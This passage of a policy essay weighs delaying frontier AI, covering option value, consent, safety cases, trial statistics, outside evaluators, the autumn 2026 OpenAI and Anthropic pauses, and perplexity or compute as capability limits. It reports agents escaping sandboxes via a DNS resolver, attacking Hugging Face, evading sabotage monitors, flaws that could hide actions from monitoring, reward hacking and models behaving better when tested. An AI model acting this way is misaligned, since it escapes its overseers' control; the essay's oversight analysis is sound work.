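Waiting can be worthwhile even if nobody makes the system safer in the meantime, because people may find out whether it is already safe. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". A developer that waits can still launch next year, but may be unable to take back a system able to kill everyone once it is released. An irreversible step therefore has a further drawback when waiting would bring information, because people lose the chance to act on what they would have learned.

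Suppose a finished system has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would kill everyone. A year of testing would reveal half of such flaws, and the developer could quickly repair any it found. If the developer launches now, people have a 90% chance of surviving to enjoy the benefits. If it waits, 0.75% of them die during the year, but the risk at launch falls to 5%, so their overall chance of surviving rises to about 94%. Waiting would still be justified if testing caught only 7% of such flaws. If testing caught none, or the developer planned to ignore the results, waiting would only add a year of deaths.

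Bostrom builds testing into one of his models. The initial risk could be any of seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. If developers ran one test immediately, a pass would lower the estimated risk to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is therefore a rule for responding to test results instead of a fixed launch date.

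Waiting can also close off options. Deaths during a delay are irreversible, and a company may not regain a lost lead. Some information may be available only to those who build the next system, which is why Amodei saw little point in pausing in 2023. Option value is therefore a stronger argument for delaying release, or for withholding a model's weights, than for delaying research that would show whether the next step is safe. But it supports continuing that research only if the developer can contain what it builds.

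### Whether the odds are fixed

Calculations like Jones's take the odds of disaster as given. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that whether a criminal can use a model to build a weapon depends on its safeguards, and that whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

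If he is right, a developer can't justify a launch just by showing that the benefits exceed the risks. It must also show that it couldn't have made the system much safer without unreasonable sacrifice. For example, by Bostrom's figures, a 50% risk of extinction is acceptable if the only alternative is never launching, because it is below the 97% limit. But if safety work halves that risk each year, the best plan is to wait almost four years and launch at a risk of about 3.4%.

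Amodei's argument also supports his call to slow down. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Even on the assumptions least favorable to delay, a two-year delay would be justified if it lowered the risk by 1.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 8.5%. The reduction he thinks is possible would easily exceed that.

However, even if choices affect the risk, good choices may not be enough. Anthropic's head of alignment science has said that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A careful company also can't control how its rivals build their systems. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company would be making that judgment despite having an interest in continuing.

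### Who takes the risk and who agrees to it

A company doesn't weigh the same losses as society. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a firm that continues after its rival has stopped, as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeds the risk of a disaster that would end them. If another year of development would raise profits by 10%, the firm would accept a risk of up to 10%. On Jones's figures, a society that gained 10% in consumption should accept a risk of no more than about 1.7%, because people value their lives at six times what they consume. Company leaders would die in a disaster too, which may make them more careful than the model suggests. But *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that people who care only about themselves should accept more risk than is good for humanity, even if they want to survive.

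The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that most people have never agreed to the gamble of developing advanced AI. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Anyone sensible would refuse. But the example doesn't refute expected value, which also favors refusing, because a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of about 146 days. The example better supports asking people before putting them at risk, as the driver does.

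In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and suggests requiring that of a solid majority of the world's population. A majority could still impose a fatal risk on the minority. People dying of diseases that AI might cure could also reasonably object to a delay they weren't asked about. A vote would at least let both groups be heard, unlike a decision by one company's board.

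Häggström and several LessWrong commenters object to what Bostrom's paper leaves out. Jan Kulveit and other commenters point out that living people also want their children to flourish and humanity to continue. Another commenter argues that a few people might use AI to hold everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. Bostrom replied that he considers the paper's perspective worth studying, but only as one part of a complete view of ethics. He also thinks governments come closer to serving current citizens than to serving all possible future people.

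Bostrom's reply is a fair defence of the research, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the figures. Jones raises a related problem with his own model, in which a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Few people would support a medical programme that killed 800 million people so that the rest could live longer. Many would find a 10% chance of extinction even worse, because extinction would leave nobody to continue.

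### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Calculating expected value requires probabilities, and estimates of extinction risk from AI range from well under 1% to far above 10%. An alternative is the precautionary approach in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. This makes it harder to use doubt as an excuse for inaction, but deciding which protections are cost-effective still requires comparing costs with benefits.

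A stricter rule would require choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. Applied to AI, it would forbid any step that had any chance of causing extinction. It would also forbid stopping if AI might be needed to prevent extinction from another cause. Because the rule ignores probabilities, it treats a likely disaster the same as one that is barely possible.

Decision-makers often don't need a precise probability. Suppose they believe a year's work would remove 30% of the risk. On the assumptions that make delay most harmful, a year's delay breaks even at a starting risk of 2.5%, because the 0.75-point reduction in risk equals the harm of waiting. They don't need to know whether the risk is 5% or 20%, since both favour waiting. If they count ten future people for each person alive today, the break-even risk falls to about 0.23%. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would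 then favour delay, so the moral choice of whom to count can matter more than the forecast.

Precaution is therefore a better argument for a delay than for a permanent halt. The losses from one more year of delay are limited and fairly easy to estimate, while extinction is permanent. But the same argument could justify another delay next year, and another after that. To keep repeated delays from becoming a permanent halt by default, decision-makers would have to redo the comparison before each one, using the remaining risk and the actual progress of safety work.

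### Approval in medicine and in AI law

The US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would use it, so a severe side effect may be acceptable in a cancer treatment but not in a headache pill. In 2005 the makers of natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug, withdrew it after some patients developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The agency allowed it back in 2006 under a programme that enrolled and monitored every patient, whereas a limit on risk alone might have kept it off the market.

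Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could accept more risk from a more useful model. It could also approve the model for the users who would benefit most, as drug regulators did with natalizumab.

The comparison partly fails because drug trials expose only a few people to risk at first. These volunteers know the dangers and can leave, and doctors stop the trial if the drug harms them. Nobody can run a similarly small trial to find out whether an AI system would cause human extinction. Patients who accept a treatment's risk also usually receive its benefit, while an AI-assisted attack may kill people who never used AI.

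AI rules rarely take benefits into account, though Anthropic's promise to weigh them in its risk reports is an exception. The disclosure rules in California, New York and the European Union don't require a developer to show that a model is worth its risks. The EU's AI Act lets authorities authorize a high-risk system before its usual assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health, but this provision covers particular uses of AI, not the training of frontier models.

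California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, came closer to a general balancing test. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. In American negligence law, whether a risk is unreasonable often depends on whether the burden of a precaution would have been smaller than the harm it could be expected to prevent. A court applying that test to a frontier model could have considered whether the developer should have waited to release it.

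## Requiring proof of safeguards before the next step

Under this requirement, a developer must show that its safeguards match what a more capable model will be able to do before it trains or releases that model. Permission depends only on this proof, not on how much the capability gain is worth, so even an extremely useful model must wait if the developer can't provide it. A negligence case, by contrast, usually begins after somebody has been hurt, and the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless.

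This criterion differs most from a capability threshold when the evidence is unclear. A company that relies on a threshold can usually continue until its tests find a dangerous ability, but one that has to prove safety must stop if a test is inconclusive. OpenAI came close to this approach in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because it could not rule out a Critical rating. But OpenAI also wrote the security rules and decided which work met them, whereas a stricter version would require the developer to convince somebody else.

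| Form of proof | Who must be convinced | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| Company risk report | The company's own leaders | Anthropic's risk reports |
| Embedded evaluators | The company's own leaders, while outsiders watch | Anthropic's arrangement since autumn 2026 |
| Independently approved safety case | A body that can refuse permission | Nuclear power and aviation |
| Consensus and consent | Scientists and the public | The Statement on Superintelligence, which no government has adopted |

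### Company reports and embedded evaluators

In the least strict version, the company assesses the risks itself, and its leaders decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's leaders, for instance, can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group. Insiders know the model best and can decide quickly, and a published report lets critics look for mistakes. But critics see only what the company chose to include, and the people judging the evidence would profit from a favourable answer.

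Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within the company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei wants them to check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. They would therefore be present during internal testing, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators in September 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and the first had begun work by November. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

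Outside reviewers can find flaws that a developer's own risk report would miss. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a pilot review by METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems that the company had not known about. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI later told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

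Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers that the bank can't withdraw, while Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. In the role Amodei describes, the evaluators verify and report but have no veto.

### Safety cases

An independent body with a veto needs something to judge, such as a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that safety cases are already common in other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that AI companies could adopt them voluntarily and governments could use them in regulation.

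A safety case divides one main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Suppose a developer wants to test a model's hacking skills and claims that its agents will not damage anyone else's systems. That could rest on three smaller claims:

1. Agents rarely try to leave the test environment.
2. The environment stops those that try.
3. Staff halt any agent that gets out before it does harm.

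A reviewer can then challenge each claim separately. In August, for example, OpenAI said it aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after being detected. If it could do serious damage in 20 minutes, the third claim would fail even if the monitors never missed anything.

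A safety case also covers only "a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A safety case for a public chatbot would not cover the same model in a hacking test with fewer safeguards. And somebody must first decide how much risk is acceptable, so a safety case can't replace a risk threshold.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers would review the safety case and that each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

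Giving several people a veto makes it harder for one manager to push a run through, but under these guidelines all of them would work for the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

### What clean trials can prove

Test results often support weaker claims than people expect. Suppose a developer gives an agent 300 independent opportunities to escape and it never does. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

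To support a claim that the rate is below p, the developer needs about 3/p trials without a failure. The table also shows what those trials would cost at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

| Claim supported at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time | About 30 | $5,000 |
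| Less than 1% | About 300 | $50,000 |
| Less than 0.1% | About 3,000 | $500,000 |
| Less than one in a million | About 3 million | $500 million |

A company whose agents carried out a million tasks a day could have 10,000 failures a day at a failure rate of 1%, but only one at a rate of one in a million. If some failures could be catastrophic, 300 trials are far too few, because even with no failures they only support a claim that the rate is below 1%. If one trial failed, the developer would need about 475 trials to support the same claim.

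This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but the agents in the Hugging Face incident communicated with one another. If 300 agents run side by side and can communicate, the developer may have run one trial of a group rather than 300 independent trials.

Even three million clean trials would not show that safeguards hold under conditions the tests left out. Suppose one real task in 1,000 exposes a network flaw that was missing from every trial, and agents exploit it one time in ten. They would escape in one task out of 10,000, which is 100 times the rate the developer thought it had ruled out. Clean trials are also weak evidence about a model that can recognise a test and behave better during it.

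A safety case can reduce the number of trials by combining several protections. In the hacking example, the developer could run 300 clean trials to support each of three claims: agents try to escape less than 1% of the time, the environment lets through less than 1% of those attempts, and staff miss less than 1% of the agents that get out. If all three hold, the chance of an unstopped escape is below one in a million (0.01^3). This takes 900 trials instead of three million, but the developer can be only about 86% confident that all three limits hold (0.95^3).

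Multiplying the protections' failure rates works only if they fail independently. An agent skilled enough to break out is probably also better at avoiding notice. If staff missed half of the agents that got out, the chance of an unstopped escape could be as high as one in 20,000. METR and Redwood found a flaw that could have hidden an agent's actions from monitors, which shows why a reviewer should be suspicious of the multiplication.

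### Scientific consensus and public consent

Even an independent regulator might accept a risk that most people would refuse. The strictest version of the criterion therefore requires a developer to satisfy scientists and the public as well. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets both conditions for lifting its proposed ban. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates and the world's two most cited scientists. A poll released with it found that about two thirds of American adults thought nobody should create superintelligence, at least until developers had proved it safe and controllable.

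Requiring scientific consensus makes it less likely that a company or regulator will misjudge the danger. Requiring public support addresses Häggström's objection that most people never agreed to the gamble. The poll suggests that some public support might follow once people thought the science was settled.

But the statement doesn't define either condition. Consensus could mean agreement among 70% of AI researchers or 95%, and public support could mean a favourable poll in one country or votes in a hundred countries. The statement also specifies no enforcer or penalty. Dean Ball, now at OpenAI, criticised its lack of detail about how a moratorium would work. The blogger Scott Alexander defended such statements as a way to motivate people to work out the details. That is a reasonable defence of an open letter, but a government could not enforce the statement as written.

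Because the ban covers only superintelligence, somebody would also have to decide when a model was close enough for it to apply.

### Amodei's steps and principles

Anyone who proposes a slowdown, as Amodei does, usually faces the question, "what would you do with the extra time?" Amodei thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, when studying alignment on the weak models available would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act as agents and deceive people, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers could study how these models go wrong and use what they learn before models reach critical levels of capability. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

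This is a convincing account of why time is more useful now than in 2023. But a year of research may fail, and a company that uses its time well may still be unable to show that its next model is safe. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time to align and safeguard their models. Someone must also decide what happens if the evaluators won't.

His September plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

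1. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic could take the first step alone. The second needs government support, partly because some agreements between rivals would be legally difficult. The third has barely begun. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in September to share information about AI dangers. But President Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

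In November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing the frontier. The first three would give regulators and the public evidence about safety, and the last two would limit how fast companies could develop AI.

Amodei calls these principles an early outline. Legislators would still have to decide how much evidence to require, how slow a pace to require, and how to punish a company that ignores the rules. He had already suggested that a federal agency modelled on the aviation regulator enforce them. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but says it isn't enough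 by itself. If a catastrophe could bankrupt the company or leave no court to sue it in, the threat of damages would not deter the company enough.

In September 2026, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Congress might not have passed a law by then, let alone set up an agency to enforce it, so companies' voluntary steps matter more.

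### OpenAI's two principles

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November is closer to a direct demand for proof. Its first principle calls for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Its second says that passing each capability threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Constantin reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

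The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start, because if people can't see what a model is doing, they will struggle to check any other claim about its safety. The test could also be demanding, and Astra would already have failed it if monitors had to catch every sabotage attempt. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors in sabotage tests, and the company released it anyway. OpenAI would have to state how many misses are acceptable if theLLM standard allowed any.

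Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the second principle, under which a company that could not demonstrate its safeguards would have to stop. But if each company can judge its own demonstration and decide when the limits should "evolve", there are no limits in practice.

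### The slowdowns of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back frontier training in the autumn, for different reasons.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Training and use of its most capable models | Pretraining of its next model, before it began |
| Trigger | An agent reached the internet on 20 September | No incident |
| Length | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Ground for resuming | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further attack tests | Better protection of the weights and better alignment |
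| Who decides | OpenAI | Anthropic |

An OpenAI agent working on an information-search task was not supposed to have internet access, but it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. It used a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that this was the first such escape OpenAI had disclosed since it announced tighter security on 18 August. The company had spent weeks strengthening its defences and testing them with attacks, yet an agent still escaped 33 days after the announcement.

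OpenAI promised to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, which means attacking its own system to look for weaknesses. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and Reuters reports that OpenAI fixed them and barred internet access before restarting on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. OpenAI's safeguards therefore depended partly on software that outsiders maintained.

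Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, so outsiders had no chance to challenge the evidence before training resumed. The company followed a rule much like the criterion, since it stopped, stated what it needed to show, and tested before continuing. But it also judged the evidence itself, and Condon reports that OpenAI expects to have to pause again.

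Anthropic's delay came at a better point, before pretraining. Thieves can't steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist yet, so improving security first avoids the risk of a theft that would be hard to reverse. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead.

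Before training starts, alignment is harder to prove than security. Engineers can inspect a data centre's security, but they can't test the behaviour of a model they haven't built. Their evidence has to come from earlier, weaker models, and the next one may behave differently. A regulator could therefore ask for proof of security before pretraining and evidence of alignment at several points during it, with the power to stop the run at each point.

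### Whether developers can meet the demand

Proof may be impossible if it means certainty, because no developer can test every situation a model will encounter. If one unanswered question were enough to stop work, nobody would train another model. Other industries don't demand certainty. Aircraft manufacturers test parts separately, add backups and calculate how failures could combine, instead of flying a new aircraft for three billion hours to show that it meets aviation's one-in-a-billion limit.

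AI developers can also gather evidence in stages. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it studied smaller runs and looked for more evidence of alignment. This is much better than starting with the largest run, although dangerous behaviour may appear only at full scale.

Some systems may be too complicated for any method to show that they are safe. If experts can't show that a system meets even a modest safety standard, that is a reason for caution, although those who want to build it could argue that the rule should give way. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful choices can make the risks very small. Requiring proof would make Anthropic supply that argument before going further.

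The demand for proof could also become a permanent ban. A regulator who approves a dangerous model will take the blame for the disaster, while few people will know which treatments arrived late because the regulator refused a safe model. The regulator therefore has a reason to keep asking for more evidence, and the criterion provides no reason to stop because it ignores benefits. After 300 clean trials, the regulator might ask for 3,000 and then three million, raising the cost from about $50,000 to $500 million.

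Legislators could reduce this danger by setting the standard before testing begins, giving the regulator a deadline, and requiring it to explain each refusal. They could also require less evidence where the possible harm is small. If a developer still couldn't meet the standard, the regulator would eventually have to consider the benefits lost to further delay. Altman and Brockman seem to accept that the wait for superintelligence might never end, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future.

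The remaining problem is that outside evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating. METR and Redwood found flaws that OpenAI had missed, but they relied on OpenAI for access and for information about what it had fixed. A company can end such an arrangement, and evaluators who hope to study its next model have a reason to soften their criticism. Amodei's legislation would include embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release and support independent assessments.

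A legal right of entry would make evaluators less dependent on the company's goodwill, but they would also need time to finish their tests. The UK AI Security Institute's results on Astra, for example, came out almost three months after the model's release. For these tests to count as proof of safety before the next step, the law would have to make the company wait for the results.

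## Measures for setting a limit on capability

OpenAI wants limits on how capable AI becomes, and Amodei wants a limit on how fast its capabilities grow. Both proposals require a unit of capability, because a regulator can't tell whether a developer has exceeded a limit without measuring the size of the gain. Tests for specific dangers, such as hacking, don't provide that unit because they leave out everything else a model can do. The table compares four broader measures.

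| Measure | What it tracks | Available before training ends? | Ways around it | Comparable between companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations done in training | Yes, from the plan for the run | Better methods and data | Mostly |
| Pretraining loss | How well the base model predicts text | Yes, before reinforcement learning starts | Worsening the score without weakening the finished model | Only on the same text, scored the same way |
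| Capability index | Results on many tests | Only for unfinished versions | Deliberate underperformance, or a poor test set-up | Yes, if one body runs the tests |
| Speed of AI-run research | How much faster models improve because of AI | It covers months of work, not one model | Choice of baseline and data | Hardly |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations that chips perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. A developer can work out the total in advance. For example, 20,000 chips that each do 500 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 116 days.

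Training compute is a convenient measure for lawmakers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has revoked, used 10^26, as do California's and New York's frontier AI laws. These thresholds are a first filter that helps officials identify the few companies worth watching and spares everyone else the paperwork, but they don't forbid anything.

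A compute threshold works only while compute is a good guide to ability, and better methods keep weakening that link. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the European threshold of 10^25.

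Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports this and adds that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That change would make up for only about 15 months of better methods if they improve sixfold a year, or about 27 months at the 2.8-fold rate that Raffel cites.

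Much of the improvement in AI models comes from sources that counting chips would not reveal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given performance 12-fold, while better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used a ten-millionth of 10^26 FLOP, and they warn that careful data selection may matter less for big models.

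Caputo feared in early 2025 that compute thresholds would fail because progress was slowing in pretraining and shifting to reasoning models. Progress in pretraining has since sped up again, but a threshold based on pretraining compute can still miss the gains from reasoning models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. The developer would still need enormous computing power for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. A limit on a company's total compute would therefore be harder to evade than a limit on each training run. But a total limit would also restrict safety research and service to customers, unless officials could distinguish those uses from capability development.

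### Pretraining loss and perplexity

Pretraining loss measures what a model got out of its pretraining instead of what the developer put in. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(next token, given the earlier ones)

Here N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39, or ln 4. The perplexity is therefore 4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

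On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity as a shared measure of capability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other training methods are "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Under his proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity would summarise broad ability in one number, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage at which some dangerous behaviour may appear.

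Pachocki also published OpenAI's own log-perplexity, or loss, scores. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November.

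That window may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in two and a half months, instead of about a year and a half at the old rate, and to 0.68 in four months, instead of nearly two and a half years. But Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be set or when it should apply.

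The steep part of the curve may not last. The LessWrong writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation for it is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. A company can catch up like that only once. The measurement also has weaknesses, since OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text from its own codebase, and newer models train more heavily on code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

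Losses are even harder to compare between companies. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, but the two companies used different texts, so this doesn't mean that Fable predicts better. Companies also split text into tokens differently. A model with a loss of 1.4 per token and four characters per token has a loss of 0.35 per character. Another with a loss of 1.6 per token and five characters per token has a loss of 0.32 per character, so it predicts better despite its higher loss per token. An outside body could solve both problems by scoring every model per character on the same secret text, written after all the models had finished training.

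A deeper problem is that nobody knows in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A limit of 0.70 would therefore give only a vague indication of how dangerous a model at that loss would be.

### Kaplan's reply

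Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praises Pachocki for publishing the data, shares Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and agrees that the world must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. To show this, he compares losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different texts, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

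| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A cap at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic chose the index, but Epoch AI's public scores show the same pattern. GPT-4.5 scores 137.2 and o3 scores 146.8, with margins of error that don't overlap. The three Sonnets score 130.0, 134.1 and 141.6.

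These examples date from 2024 and early 2025, when pretraining was advancing slowly and reinforcement learning quickly. In 2026 both measures improved together at Anthropic, but not in a fixed ratio. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, with almost the same rise in the index.

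Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate loss with almost no downside. A developer could worsen its measured loss without weakening the finished product by changing how it ends pretraining, training partly towards another goal, or formatting its text slightly differently from the test. Customers never see the loss, so they wouldn't complain. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, where a model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity, however capable it was. An evaluator with access to the model could catch such crude tricks by briefly retraining it on ordinary text and measuring again, but subtler choices would be hard to distinguish from honest engineering.

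Kaplan's last safety objection is that a company that had reached the cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on a smaller base model, which could make models worse behaved. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with rewards. If a reward is badly designed, the model learns to maximize the score instead of doing what people wanted. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that flawed environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

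Kaplan supports this with misbehaviour scores from an automated audit of four models that went through the same later training. The scores improve as the base models get stronger, falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But four models are very little evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have scored well only because it behaves better when tested.

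However, OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors can improve at the same rate. OpenAI's monitors missed at least one sabotage attempt in its tests of Astra, which makes his reply less reassuring.

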